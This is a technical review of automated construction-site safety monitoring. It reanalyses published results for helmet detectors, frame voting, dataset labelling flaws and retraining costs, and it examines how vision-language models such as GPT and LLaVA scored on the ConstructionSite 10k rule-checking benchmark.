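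The system accepts a helmet only if the distance from its box to the nearest of the five facial points is at most 0.4 times the box's shorter side. A point inside the box counts as zero distance. The worn helmet in the example above is 44 pixels wide and 35 high, so the limit is 14 pixels. If the worker's eyes are 8 pixels below the helmet's lower edge, the helmet passes. Some tolerance is necessary because a hard hat normally sits above the eyes. The helmet at the hip is more than 100 pixels from the face and fails. A helmet held just under the chin could still pass.

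Ryu and colleagues compared their system with two sizes of plain YOLO11. The last column below is an estimate. The reported precision, recall and false-positive counts imply that the test contained about 816 worn helmets.

| System | Precision | Recall | Helmets wrongly accepted | Worn helmets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11n | 89.6% | 95.9% | 91 | about 33 |
| YOLO11s | 92.6% | 96.4% | 63 | about 29 |
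| Ryu and colleagues | 95.5% | 93.8% | 36 | about 51 |

The new system makes 27 fewer false helmet detections than YOLO11s but misses about 22 more helmets that workers are wearing. Its F1 score is almost the same, at 0.946 against 0.944 for YOLO11s. A false detection can hide a violation, and a missed helmet can cause a false alarm.

That may be a poor trade-off on a site where nearly everyone complies. Among 1,000 workers of whom 990 wear helmets, missing 6.2% of helmets instead of 3.6% means about 61 false alarms instead of 36. The benefit is limited to those of the ten bareheaded workers who have a helmet, or something like one, close enough to mislead a plain detector. The trade-off looks better on a site where people often carry their helmets.

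It is also unclear how much accuracy has improved since 2021. Xiong and Tang reported an F1 of 0.97 for hard hats on the image collection they created, which Ryu and colleagues used to train their helmet detector. The two papers may count errors differently, so their scores are not strictly comparable. The newer work improves most clearly on speed.

### Voting across frames

A system that waits for several frames before raising an alert must identify the same worker in each frame. A tracker uses the recent movement of each worker's box to predict its position in the next frame, then assigns that worker's identity number to the new box that best matches in position and appearance. The system can then store each worker's recent results and raise an alert only when enough of them show a missing helmet.

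Suppose the detector checks one frame a second and is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the worker is wearing a helmet. An alert requires at least three "bareheaded" results in the last five frames. If the errors are independent, the chance that a helmeted worker triggers an alert in any set of five frames is about 0.12%. Ten helmeted workers in view for eight hours would then produce about 330 false flags, compared with 14,400 if every "bareheaded" result raised a flag. Many of the 330 would come from overlapping sets of frames and merge into fewer alerts.

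Voting across frames delays the alert. When a worker takes off a helmet, the system needs three bareheaded frames, so the alert comes two to three seconds later even if every detection is correct. If the rule required five out of five, false flags would almost disappear, but the alert would take at least four seconds, and one missed detection would postpone it further. A few seconds hardly matter when a supervisor needs a minute to reach the worker, but they matter a great deal when someone crosses under a suspended load in four seconds and leaves the picture before the system has enough frames to raise an alert.

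Running the detector on all 25 frames a second would shorten the delay, since five votes would take only a fifth of a second. The votes would be less useful, though, because five frames that close together are nearly the same picture. If glare hides the helmet in one, it probably hides it in all five.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that errors in different frames are independent. Suppose that 4% of helmeted workers are in a position where the detector fails every time, perhaps because a scaffold pole covers the helmet, and that momentary errors make up the remaining one percentage point of the 5% error rate. Voting removes nearly all the momentary errors but none of the lasting ones, so the error rate falls to about 4%, rather than the 0.12% calculated under independence. The error rate on a real site will fall between these two values, depending on how much people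 move.

The voting rule also affects how many violations a system misses. Sriram and colleagues track workers and collect detections over a sliding window to reduce the effect of brief obstructions and detector noise. Their system flags any worker whose hard hat, vest or gloves remain unobserved after the window. This wording suggests that a single sighting is enough to clear someone. If so, a longer window makes missed violations more likely. Assuming again that errors are independent, a detector that wrongly reports a helmet on 5% of bareheaded frames would clear about 40% of bareheaded workers in a ten-frame window, while a majority vote would clear almost none of them. Sriram and colleagues process the video after the shift, so their results can inform the next day's briefing but cannot prompt a worker to put a helmet back on during the shift.

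Tracking also introduces errors. Sriram and colleagues point out that construction workers are hard to tell apart by appearance because they wear similar vests and helmets. If two of them cross in front of the camera and the tracker swaps their identities, a bareheaded worker can be credited with several seconds of the other's "helmet" votes. If the tracker loses someone behind a parked lorry and assigns a new number when they reappear, the count restarts from zero.

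## Separate models for each rule and the work of retraining them

A helmet detector with a matching rule and a tracker still checks only one safety rule. Sites have many others, on vests, harnesses, scaffolds, floor openings and distances from machines. Developers can train a separate model for each rule or one detector with many categories. Either way, people have to collect and label pictures for every rule, and repeat part of that work when the rules or the site change.

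### A detector with 28 categories

Mohy, Bassioni and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Enabled Computer Vision Model for Automated Safety Compliance in Construction*, trained a single detector with 28 categories on a dataset of 55,594 images. To choose the categories, they started with the construction cases in OSHA's Severe Injury Reports from January 2015 to March 2024. They used text-mining software to extract hazards, equipment and injuries from the written accounts, then grouped these keywords into themes. Falls, blows from objects or machinery, and electrical accidents were the most common. They made the final selection by weighing coverage of the hazards against the number of pictures available.

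The availability of pictures seems to have had a large influence on which categories were labelled. The team's summary of hazards from American injury reports includes poor lighting, slippery surfaces and work without a harness, which the team describes as critical for preventing fatal falls. The 28 labelled categories include bricks, wood, handcarts and banners with safety slogans, but none of these hazards. The injury data shaped the list of categories, but the images came from other sources, about 95% from web searches and the rest from construction professionals.

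The image counts are very uneven. The last column below assumes that the 15% of images kept for testing had the same mix as the whole collection.

| Category | Images | Test images (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 11,064 | 1,660 |
| Hard hat | 10,312 | 1,547 |
| Vest | 6,585 | 988 |
| Safety equipment not worn | 3,336 | 500 |
| Open hole | 207 | 31 |
| Gloves | 198 | 30 |
| Goggles | 189 | 28 |
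| Handcart | 128 | 19 |
| Missing scaffold | 101 | 15 |

One category covers all missing equipment, so the supervisor cannot tell from an alert whether a helmet or a vest is missing.

Mohy and colleagues changed five parts of YOLOv8. Contextual Transformer blocks combine the features at each position with those around it, which might help the network distinguish a worker beside an excavator from a worker alone. Triplet Attention strengthens informative features and weakens background ones. ACON replaces a fixed step in the network's calculations with one whose shape the network learns. CARAFE enlarges the coarse grids according to their content, to keep small objects sharp. Wise-IoU affects only training, where it gives the most weight to boxes of middling quality and less to those that are already good or badly wrong.

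The team compared the result with plain YOLOv8 on its own images and on SHEL5K, a public set of 5,000 helmet images.

| Test images | Model | Precision | Recall | mAP at IoU 0.5 | mAP at IoU 0.5–0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own, 28 categories | YOLOv8 | 64% | 69% | 68% | 41% |
| Own, 28 categories | Mohy and colleagues | 68% | 79% | 75% | 47% |
| SHEL5K | YOLOv8 | 90% | 62% | 68% | 43% |
| SHEL5K | Mohy and colleagues | 88% | 63% | 70% | 43% |

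The ten-point gain in recall on the team's own images is substantial, though about one box in three is still wrong. Because the team made all five changes together, the results don't show which ones helped. The abstract gives a precision of 0.89 and a stricter mAP of 0.45, a pair that matches neither set of results. The conclusion also refers to a site case study that the paper does not describe.

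On SHEL5K, the new detector's mAP is only slightly higher than plain YOLOv8's and well below the best earlier results. Otgonbold, Gochoo and colleagues (2022), who introduced the dataset in *SHEL5K*, reached an mAP of 86% at an IoU of 0.5 with a small version of YOLOv5 and 88% with their best model. They trained YOLOv5 for 500 passes through the images, while Mohy and colleagues trained every model for 100. Training length and model size may well matter more here than the redesigned network.

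Mohy and colleagues give no results by category, but their weakest categories are probably those with the fewest images. Any results for such small categories would be very uncertain. If a detector found 12 of 15 missing scaffolds, its measured recall would be 80%, but its true recall could plausibly lie anywhere from 52% to 96%. To make up for the imbalance between categories, the team relied on altered copies of images and a training loss that emphasises difficult examples. However, it made altered copies for all categories, so the copying alone still leaves about 55 hard-hat images for every image of goggles. Flipping a photograph of goggles also does not show the network a new style of goggles.

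### What puts a trained model out of date

A changed rule does not always require retraining. If a site extends its helmet zone to the car park, someone redraws the zone in the rule check and leaves the detector alone. Retraining becomes necessary when the rule concerns something the detector has no category for. *YOLO-DCRCF*, a detector for power-grid work, needed a new dataset of 626 images with 675 labelled gloves to check gloves as well as helmets. *PPE detector* had to extend an existing dataset from six categories to eight. Most public datasets cover only hard hats and safety clothing, according to *Action Recognition based Industrial Safety Violation Detection* (2024), so suitable images are often unavailable.

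New equipment can cause detection errors even when the rule stays the same. In early tests by Karlsson and colleagues, the detector sometimes mistook ordinary caps for hard hats until they added pictures of caps as counterexamples. Conversely, a detector trained on hard hats with brims may not recognise a brimless climbing-style helmet.

Backgrounds, machines and clothing change from site to site, and a new season brings hoods, snow and low sun. *Autonomous Construction-Site Safety Inspection Using Mobile Robots* (2025) notes that surveys repeatedly list scarce data, differences between sites and the burden of retraining as the main barriers to using task-specific models. The burden is heaviest for companies that have few labelled images or whose sites change fast, as most building sites do.

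Moving a camera changes both the angle and the size of everything in view. Moving it from 20 metres away to 40 shrinks a head from 24 pixels wide to 12, so the head covers a quarter of the area it did before. On the smallest objects, the models that Wójcik and colleagues tested generally did not exceed an average precision of 25%, and most stayed well below 20%, although the best model passed 60% overall. Retraining can teach a detector the new angle but cannot restore detail that the camera no longer records, so a longer lens may be the better remedy.

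None of these changes produces an error message. The detector keeps drawing boxes, and if it starts to miss bare heads after a camera moves, alerts fall just as they would if more workers wore helmets.

### Why a new category means relabelling old images

Suppose Mohy and colleagues wanted to add harnesses to their detector. They could collect 1,000 new photographs, label the harnesses and add the photographs to the old collection. But the old collection already shows workers in harnesses, which nobody labelled. During training, any box the detector draws without a matching human label counts as a mistake. If 2,000 old images contain unlabelled harnesses, training rewards the detector for finding harnesses in 1,000 images and penalises it for finding them in 2,000, so it learns, in effect, that most harnesses are background.

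The SHEL5K dataset shows how badly missing labels can affect training. Its 5,000 images come from an older dataset, SHD, which had labels for helmets, heads and people, but only 751 for people. Otgonbold and colleagues relabelled all the images and found about 20,000 people, so the old labels had covered roughly one in 27. A large YOLOv5 model had an average precision of 0.03% for people when trained on the old labels and 83% when trained on the new ones.

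Those two scores are not strictly comparable, because each model was tested on a different set of labels. In the old test, a correct box around an unlabelled person counted as a false alarm, which unfairly lowered precision. But the missing labels can't explain the low recall, because recall counts only labelled people. The model found about one in 200 of them, so it had learned to ignore people.

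Relabelling takes time. Otgonbold and colleagues raised the number of labels from 25,502 to 75,570. In the harness example, someone would have to check all 55,594 old images. At ten seconds each, that would take about 154 hours, or twice as long if two people reviewed every image, as Mohy and colleagues arranged for their own collection. Developers can instead stop penalising the detector for predicting harnesses in the old images, but then it has fewer examples of straps, ropes and hoses that are not harnesses.

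Mohy and colleagues' collection may already have this problem. Their image counts for the 28 categories add up to exactly 55,594, so each image appears under only one category in the table, although a typical site photograph shows a worker, a hard hat and a vest together. This could just be how the images were counted. But if the annotators labelled only one category per image, the detector has learned to treat thousands of hard hats as background, which would help explain its modest scores.

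### How new training can erase old skills

If a detector that recognises helmets is trained further on new images of harnesses, without the old images, it may get better at harnesses but worse at helmets. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network uses the same numbers, called weights, for all its categories, so training on harnesses adjusts weights that also help to recognise helmets. If the new images contain no labelled helmets, nothing in the training corrects the damage.

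Fine-tuning on too little data can also make a model fit the few examples too closely or even perform worse, as Guo, Wong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enhancing Visual-LLM Through Prompt Engineering and Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They give this as a reason not to fine-tune a vision-language model for site safety, where pictures of unsafe behaviour are scarce, but the risk applies to detectors too.

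Developers usually protect the old categories by mixing some old, fully labelled images into every round of training. The glove images for *YOLO-DCRCF* include 934 labelled helmets, so that set at least covers the older category as well as the new one. Developers can also freeze part of the network so that training cannot alter it. Whichever method they use, they need to test the old categories again, because a model can score well on harnesses even if it has got worse at detecting helmets.

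### Training on one dataset and testing on another

The most direct way to measure how well a detector works on unfamiliar images is to train it on one dataset and test it on another, with no further training. Helmet researchers rarely report this test, and some evaluations that sound like it include training on the second dataset. In *A PPE detection method based on the advanced YOLOv11 architecture*, Barlybayev, Amangeldy and colleagues (2026) reported an mAP of 90.3% on the CHV dataset and 91.3% in a "cross-dataset" evaluation on another, GDUT-HWD. But they trained the detector afresh on half of GDUT-HWD before testing it on the other half. The result shows that their design can learn either dataset, but not that a detector trained on CHV would work on GDUT-HWD.

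Even a proper test between these two datasets would be fairly easy, because CHV takes its images from GDUT-HWD and a third dataset, SHWD. Barlybayev and colleagues searched for copies of CHV's test images in GDUT-HWD and found none, which is odd given CHV's sources. The test images may all happen to come from SHWD, or the search may have missed cropped copies.

That leaves the size of the drop for helmets unsettled, but pedestrian detection offers a parallel. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020) reports tests of several detectors that were trained on one set of street scenes, CityPersons, and tested on another, Caltech. All of them lost accuracy, though one general-purpose detector scored nearly as well as it had when trained on Caltech. The ranking also changed, with a standard Faster R-CNN doing worse than another version of the same detector when both were trained on Caltech, but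 better when both were trained on CityPersons. By analogy, the helmet detector with the best published score may not be the best one for a new site.

Differences in labelling make such tests harder to interpret. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out that a detector can score lower because the new images look different or because the new dataset labels objects differently. Helmet datasets have the second problem. In SHWD the label "person" means a bare head, while in SHD it means a whole person. A detector trained on SHWD and tested on SHD could find every bare head, label each one "person", and have nearly all of those boxes marked wrong.

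### The classroom heads in SHWD

The Safety Helmet Wearing Dataset (SHWD) is one of the most widely used helmet datasets. *SafetyHelmetWearing-Dataset*, its description by GitHub user njvisionpower (2019), lists 7,581 images with 9,044 helmeted heads and 111,514 bare ones. The helmet images came from Google and Baidu searches, and "some" of the bare heads came from SCUT-HEAD, a head-counting dataset.

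Many of the heads in SCUT-HEAD belong to students. *Detecting Heads using Feature Refine Net and Cascaded Multi-Scale Architecture* (2018), which introduced the dataset, describes 2,000 images from monitoring cameras in university classrooms, with 67,321 labelled heads, and 2,405 Internet images, with 43,930. The total, 111,251, is 263 less than the number of bare heads in SHWD, so "some" probably means nearly all of them, and about 60% of SHWD's bare heads likely come from classrooms.

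In the training images, bare heads mostly appear indoors, in rows, above desks, while helmets appear near scaffolding and machinery. A detector can therefore partly separate the two by their surroundings without learning much about helmets. This is dangerous on a building site, because the detector can mistake a bareheaded worker in front of a scaffold for one wearing a helmet.

A normal test would not reveal the problem, because test images drawn at random from SHWD contain the same classrooms. If all the SCUT-HEAD labels are in the dataset, a detector could find all of those heads, miss every other bare head, and still have a recall of 99.8%. Otgonbold and colleagues report an mAP of 92% for YOLOv5 on SHWD, higher than on any other helmet dataset they tried. The shortcut may explain some of that score, though they attribute it to SHWD having only two categories. A fairer test would count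 only bareheaded people on building sites.

Some later users of the dataset don't seem to know what is in it. Otgonbold and colleagues swap the two counts and conclude that SHWD has very few bare heads. *Enhanced YOLOv8n-Based Three-Module Lightweight Helmet Detection System* gives the dataset's size as 17,839 images. *Optimizing Helmet Use Detection in Construction Sites via Fuzzy Logic-Based State Tracking* describes scenes of traffic, indoor work and construction but does not mention classrooms. Its researchers sensibly also checked their system on three real site videos.

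### Twelve rules on twenty sites

Suppose a contractor monitors 12 rules with 12 models, and each model wrongly flags 1% of compliant observations, independently of the others. A fully compliant observation then has an 88.6% chance (0.99^12) of passing all 12 checks, and an 11.4% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

In practice the errors will not be independent. If glare always causes all 12 models to err together, only 1% of observations trigger a false alarm, but each of those produces 12 flags. If no two models ever err together, the share is 12%. In every case, the total is 12 false flags per 100 observations. If errors were independent, keeping the share of affected observations to 1% would require each model to wrongly flag only about 0.08% of them, a specificity of about 99.92%.

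The work of testing grows in the same way. Twelve rules on 20 sites make 240 combinations, and a model that works for one may fail for another. For each combination, a tester needs around 140 real violations to measure a recall of about 90% to within five percentage points, and around 1,500 compliant observations to measure a specificity of about 99% to within half a percentage point. This makes 1,640 checks per combination and 393,600 in total. At five seconds a check, one full round takes about 547 hours, or nearly 14 working weeks for one person.

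Finding the violations may take longer than checking them. If 1% of observations show a violation, a tester must review about 14,000 observations to collect 140 violations. Hundreds of frames of the same worker without a hard hat would not count as separate evidence. Contractors could stage some violations, or test a sample of sites and accept more uncertainty about the others.

How much of this work a change requires depends on how the models are built. The table shows the number of combinations that need retesting, treating each site as one camera view.

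| Change | 12 separate models | One network, fully retrained |
|---|---|---|
| One rule changes on all sites | 20 | 240 |
| One camera moves, no retraining | 12 | 12 |
| Retraining of every rule for winter | 240 | 240 |

The 240 in the first row includes the 11 unchanged rules because retraining alters results even when the images stay the same. Barlybayev and colleagues trained their baseline detector five times on identical images, changing only the random starting point, and the standard deviation of its average precision for red helmets was 2.3 percentage points.

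### The case for narrow models

Narrow models are fast. Barlybayev and colleagues' detector needs about 5 milliseconds per image on a workstation graphics card, so 12 models of that speed could run one after another in 60 milliseconds. One card could run all 12 on one frame per second from each of about 16 cameras. The cheaper processors inside cameras would be slower.

They also need little computing to train. Al-Khiami and ElHadad (2024), in *Enhancing Construction Site Safety Using AI*, trained a detector of worn and missing helmets, vests and safety shoes on 2,934 images, using one consumer graphics card, an RTX 2060. Training took 23.33 hours, and the detector reached a precision of 89% and a recall of 92%. Those figures are probably a little high, because the team used the same 816 images to choose the best version of the model and to score it. Otgonbold and colleagues trained a medium-sized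 YOLOv5 in 2.7 hours, and its mAP was less than two points below that of a version that took 6.3 hours. Computing is evidently a small part of the work compared with labelling and testing.

A model that checks one rule is easier to test because the tester needs labels only for that rule. The tester can also set the alert threshold for each rule separately, for example accepting more false alarms for harnesses than for vests. Specialised training can cover equipment that broad detectors leave out. Mohy and colleagues, whose 28 categories do not include harnesses, cite a harness detector by Xu and colleagues with 97.7% precision and 89.3% recall.

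Developers can combine some of these advantages with a shared network like the one Ryu and colleagues built by adding a small separate part for each rule. To add a rule, they freeze the shared network and train only the new part. Performance on the other rules cannot get worse because none of their weights change, and the new part needs labels only for its own category. In the table above, the number of tests needed after changing one rule falls from 240 back to 20.

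Sharing features between models saves work only while those features suit the new task. If they lose the detail of thin harness straps, or if winter changes the look of every image, developers have to retrain the shared part and test everything again. Each new kind of equipment also still needs its own labelled pictures. Guo and colleagues try to avoid this labelling by giving a general model the safety rules as text that anyone can edit.

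## ConstructionSite 10k: general models asked to apply written rules

Typing a new safety rule into a vision-language model saves work only if the model applies the rule correctly. In *Are Large Pre-trained Vision Language Models Effective Construction Safety Inspectors?*, Chen and Zou (2025) tested this by giving general models photographs of building sites and four written rules, then comparing the answers with human labels. They published the images and labels as a benchmark called ConstructionSite 10k.

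The 10,013 photographs come from MOCS, a public collection that An and colleagues assembled from various construction projects. Chen and Zou kept only images that were clear, acceptably lit and not obscured by mosaics, so the benchmark is probably easier than a live feed with glare or rain on the lens. It also contains few distant views, with Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) counting 334 among the 3,004 test images in *AVA-VLM*.

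The benchmark has three tasks:

- Describe the scene, including people, machines and materials.
- Name any of the four rules that someone is breaking, explain each violation in a sentence or two, and draw a box around it.
- Find excavators, steel reinforcing bars and workers in white hard hats.

Chen and Zou wrote about 2,000 of the reference descriptions by hand. OpenAI's GPT-4V drafted the rest, and people corrected the drafts, which cut the time per description by about 20%. The test set has 3,004 images, so at least about 1,000 of its reference descriptions began as GPT-4V drafts. This gives GPT models an advantage in the description task, where they came closest to the references. The violation labels, which matter more for safety monitoring, don't have this problem because Chen and Zou made them by hand.

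### The four rules and their conditions

Chen and Zou based the PPE rule on guidelines from WorkSafeBC, the workplace-safety regulator of British Columbia, and adapted the other three from research on Chinese sites. The wording is a little rough:

1. "Use of basic PPE when on foot at construction sites", followed by a list of equipment.
2. "Use of safety harness when working from a height of three meters", if "the edges are without any edge protection".
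3. "Adoption of edge protection or edge warning including guardrails, fences". This covers "underground projects three meters in depth" that have a "steep retaining wall" and a place "for human to stand".
4. "Appearance of worker in the blind spots of the operator" while also "within the operation radius" of an excavator that is working or has an operator inside.

The list in the first rule contains further conditions:

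| Situation | Required equipment |
|---|---|
| On foot, at any time | Hard hat, clothes covering shoulders and legs, shoes covering the toes |
| On foot at night | Also a high-visibility reflective vest |
| Cutting, welding, grinding or drilling | Also a face shield or safety glasses |

"On foot" excludes a driver sitting in a cab. Vests are required only at night, so a model that overlooks this condition will raise false alarms during the day. Kim and colleagues show the opposite error, in which one of their fine-tuned models described a night scene as well lit and reported no violation. Whether eye protection is required depends on the task, and one photograph may not show whether a worker is using a grinder or just carrying it.

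Even so, this rule is easier to apply than the federal duty, because it requires a hard hat from everyone on foot whether or not anything could hit them. The other rules need more judgement. Two of them depend on a distance of three metres, which a model has to estimate from a flat image. The first three rules describe what people should do, but the fourth describes a violation, so a model that interprets all four the same way could confuse compliance with violation on the fourth.

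ConstructionSite 10k has no label for cases where the image does not show enough to judge, such as when a wall hides a worker's shoes. *SafeSceneReason* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for industrial safety more broadly, marks equipment as missing only if the relevant part of the body is visible and the equipment is clearly absent. If the image does not show whether the equipment is worn, it is marked as unknown. A monitoring system could also classify equipment as present, missing or unknown, and alert the supervisor only when it is marked missing.

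### How GPT-4 and LLaVA applied the rules

Chen and Zou tested GPT-4V (version 1106-preview), GPT-4o (version 2024-05-13) and several smaller open models, including LLaVA v1.5 (13 billion parameters) and LLaVA v1.6 (34 billion). They label the violation results only "GPT", so it is unclear which of the two OpenAI models produced them. Both OpenAI models are now more than two years old, so the scores are best treated as historical.

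For the violation task, each model received a photograph and all four rules in one prompt. The table gives the zero-shot results. Its second column is also the precision a model would get by flagging images at random.

| Rule | Test images with a violation | GPT precision | GPT recall | LLaVA 13B precision | LLaVA 13B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. PPE | 10.8% | 20.4% | 76.4% | 12.0% | 54.0% |
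| 2. Harness | 0.8% | 2.7% | 85.7% | 1.0% | 42.9% |
| 3. Edge protection | 2.1% | 5.3% | 87.7% | 2.2% | 33.8% |
| 4. Excavator | 0.8% | 3.7% | 84.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |

LLaVA 13B did hardly better than chance on any rule. GPT's precision was two to five times the random level, so it clearly got useful information from the images. It also found most violations of every rule without any training on construction sites. But the four precision figures imply that it made about 3,500 reports in total, of which only about 340 were correct.

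Around 2,600 of the test images break none of the rules, and GPT correctly passed only 24.6% of them. If a camera sent one violation-free image a minute for eight hours, GPT would raise an alert on about 360 of the 480. Using GPT as a first filter would not save much work. It passed about 660 of the 3,004 test images, so a person would still have to check the other 78%. Roughly 20 of the images it passed did contain a violation.

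Giving GPT five worked examples raised its recall on PPE to 89.4% but lowered its precision to 18.2%. With one example, LLaVA 34B passed 88.7% of the compliant images and found only 13.0% of the PPE violations, which does not fit Chen and Zou's description of all the models as having high recall and low precision.

The results for the harness and excavator rules are also less certain than those for PPE, because the test set has only about 25 violations of each. GPT found 18 of what appear to have been 21 harness violations, so its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 97%.

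### Boxes and explanations

GPT was poor at showing where a violation was. For PPE violations it correctly reported, its boxes had an average IoU of 11.9% with the human-drawn boxes, or 14.0% when it was given five examples. Two boxes of equal size with an IoU of 12% share only about a fifth of their area, so a supervisor could easily look at the wrong worker.

Chen and Zou summarise the overlap for violation regions as below 20%, but LLaVA 13B reached 20.0% for PPE and GPT reached 30.6% for missing edge protection. GPT's figure may be higher because an open edge fills more of the picture than a bare head. However, these averages leave out every violation that a model missed.

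The models also had trouble locating objects named in the prompt. GPT's average IoU, counting only images that contained the objects, was 28.6% for excavators and 5.9% for workers in white hard hats. Grounding DINO, a model designed to locate objects described in text, scored 63.9% for excavators but only 12.9% for the workers. Picking out workers by helmet colour requires linking a particular item to a particular person, as does checking PPE.

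Chen and Zou used another language model, Llama 3 8B, to grade the explanations. It awarded up to two points each for relevance to the rule, agreement with the human explanation, and identifying the specific violator. Its scores correlated strongly with human scores on a sample that people also graded (a Pearson coefficient of 0.91). GPT averaged 4.5 out of 6 on PPE and at least 5.6 on the other rules.

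The lower PPE score may mean that some of GPT's correct reports were correct by luck. The benchmark scores per image, so a report of a missing vest at noon, which is not a violation, counts as correct if another worker in the photograph has no hard hat.

### What the students' scores say about the labels

Chen and Zou also gave the images and prompts to graduate students in civil engineering, but do not say how many. Kim and colleagues cite the students' PPE result, a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 66.6%, as a "human upper bound". That means the students reported 215 of the 323 labelled violations and raised about 10 false alarms.

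Chen and Zou conclude that the students' high precision validates the labels. When a student reported a PPE violation, the labels nearly always included it, so the labels probably omit few obvious ones. But precision is much weaker evidence about the 108 labelled violations that the students did not report. Chen and Zou attribute these to engineers overlooking even obvious dangers. The students may instead have seen some of these cases, such as a shirt that leaves part of a shoulder bare, and not considered them violations. Showing the students those 108 images again, with the labels, would help to separate the two explanations.

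The labels for edge protection look much weaker. The students had a precision of 59.4% and a recall of 60.3%. They agreed with the labels on 38 violations, reported about 26 that are not in the labels, and did not report 25 that are. People who had all read the same rule agreed on fewer than half of the about 89 cases that either side counted as violations. The rule's wording may be too vague, or the labels may be wrong. Small differences between models on this rule therefore mean little, but neither problem would come close to explaining GPT's precision of 5.3%.

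"Upper bound" is a misleading name for the students' score, because GPT had higher recall than the students on PPE, edge protection and excavators. The students were much better at avoiding false alarms, passing 98.3% of the compliant images.

The students and the models also seem to have been scored against slightly different labels. GPT correctly reported 18 harness violations for a recall of 85.7%, which implies a total of 21, while the students correctly reported 23 for a recall of 92.0%, which implies a total of 25. If GPT's total were also 25 and it had missed the four additional violations, its recall would fall to 72%. The PPE totals are 322 for GPT and 323 for the students, so the difference there hardly matters.

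### Why the copied GPT scores do not fit a PPE-only test

Kim and colleagues list the earlier GPT, LLaVA and student scores next to results for their own fine-tuned models, which they tested only on the PPE rule. Their test set has 2,896 images, of which 303 (10.5%) contain a PPE violation. They left out 108 images, probably those that break any of the other three rules.

In a PPE-only test, every image either has a PPE violation or does not, and the two recall figures determine the precision for any given share of violations. GPT's row has a recall of 76.4% for violations and 24.6% for compliant images, so it would have wrongly flagged 75.4% of the compliant ones. If *p* is the share of images with a violation, then:

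Precision = 0.764*p* / (0.764*p* + 0.754(1 − *p*))

The listed precision of 20.4% requires *p* to be about 20%, twice the actual share. The same row lists a precision of 97.0% for "no violation", which would require *p* to be about 3%, so no single PPE-only test could produce both figures.

The likely explanation is that Chen and Zou's models could flag a compliant image under any of four rules. If GPT wrongly reported a missing harness, the error lowered its recall for compliant images but did not affect its precision on PPE. With violations in 10.5% of images, a model with these two recall figures in a PPE-only test would have a precision of about 10.6%.

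Kim and colleagues rank the models by "overall F1", the average of the F1 scores for violations and for compliant images. GPT scores 35.7%, partly because of false alarms about harnesses, edges and excavators, which the fine-tuned models did not have to check. Counting only its PPE reports on the original test set would raise its score to about 54%, much closer to the 62.0% of the simplest fine-tuned model but still below it.

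The measure can also rank a model that reports no violations above one that detects some. An untuned Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters reported none but scored 47.3%, well ahead of GPT. The F1 for violations is more informative for a safety monitor, and on that measure Qwen scored zero and GPT scored 32.2%.

### One rule at a time, in ten wordings

Sahraoui suspected that the long prompt with all four rules had confused the models. In the second half of the Houston thesis, two small open models, Molmo 7B and Qwen2-VL 2B, checked only the PPE rule and answered yes or no. Each model first answered one short question per image, then ten differently worded versions of it, such as "Scan left-to-right: any person without basic PPE?" The majority answer to the ten versions counted as the model's final answer.

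In the thesis, the small models scored far higher than the larger ones. Molmo had an F1 of 61.5% with one wording and 67.2% with ten, and Qwen had 66.7% and 72.6%, compared with 32.2% for GPT. Sahraoui concludes that small models with clear prompts can match or exceed large commercial ones on this task.

The comparison is unfair because the images were different. Sahraoui used only 100 images, of which about 49 probably contained a violation, because 33, 39 and 48 out of 49 give the reported recall of 67.3%, 79.6% and 98.0%. In the full test set, only 10.8% of images contain a violation, which by itself lowers precision.

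The table gives each model's estimated precision on both sets of images, assuming its recall and false-alarm rate do not change.

| Model and prompt | Recall | Precision with 49% violations | Precision with 10.8% violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, four rules | 76.4% | about 67% | 20.4% (reported) |
| GPT, four rules, five examples | 89.4% | about 64% | 18.2% (reported) |
| Molmo, one wording | 48.0% | 85.7% (reported) | about 42% |
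| Molmo, ten wordings | 79.6% | 58.2% (reported) | about 15% |
| Qwen, one wording | 67.3% | 66.0% (reported) | about 20% |
| Qwen, ten wordings | 98.0% | 67.2% (reported) | about 20% |

On images like Sahraoui's, GPT would have had an F1 of about 71%, higher than that of either version of Molmo or of Qwen with one wording. Most of the small models' apparent lead therefore comes from the mix of images. Molmo with one wording may still have an advantage in precision, but that estimate is based on only four false alarms, and its plausible range is 23% to 72%.

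Qwen's best result also contains an error. A precision of 67.2% and a recall of 98.0% give an F1 of 79.7%, not the printed 72.6%. If the F1 and the recall are right, the precision was about 58%.

It is also unclear whether asking about one rule at a time helped. Sahraoui did not run the small models with all four rules at once, so the thesis has no baseline for the short prompts. Chen and Zou made this comparison for LLaVA 13B, in a run they label "chain-of-thought". When they asked about each rule separately, precision on PPE stayed at 12.0% and recall rose from 54.0% to 55.0%. Precision on the other three rules rose, but only to between 2% and 6%, and recall fell for two of them. A stronger model might benefit more. Testing this would require giving one model the same images with both kinds of prompt.

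Voting made Molmo report more violations but did not make it better at distinguishing them from compliant scenes. With one wording, Molmo flagged 48% of the violations and about 8% of the compliant images, a gap of 40 percentage points. With ten wordings, it flagged 80% and 55%, a gap of 25 points. For Qwen, the gap grew from 34 points to 52 if the printed precision is right, but shrank to about 29 if the printed F1 is right. Ten answers from the same model about the same photograph probably share many errors, as do votes on nearly identical video frames.

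Sahraoui also tried more than 20 prompts and refined them until the answers resembled those of larger models. If the refining was done on the same 100 images, the scores are somewhat too high. Each image took six to eight seconds on a modest graphics card. If that is the time for one question, asking ten wordings of a single rule would take over a minute per image, and asking ten wordings of each of 12 rules would take about 14 minutes.

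### Tests of newer models

No one appears to have published results for the leading 2026 models on ConstructionSite 10k. Any future scores will need some caution, because the images and labels are public and may have been in the models' training data. For now, the best evidence about these models comes from other benchmarks.

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 93.2% of Zhu and colleagues' compliance questions correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.5% and Claude Fable 5 82.4%. These scores are not directly comparable with precision or recall on site photographs, because the benchmark draws on accident reports as well as workplace images, many of its questions are multiple choice, and only 74 of its 1,000 test questions concern compliance. Still, the scores suggest that recent models can apply a safety rule well when a question directs them to the relevant evidence.

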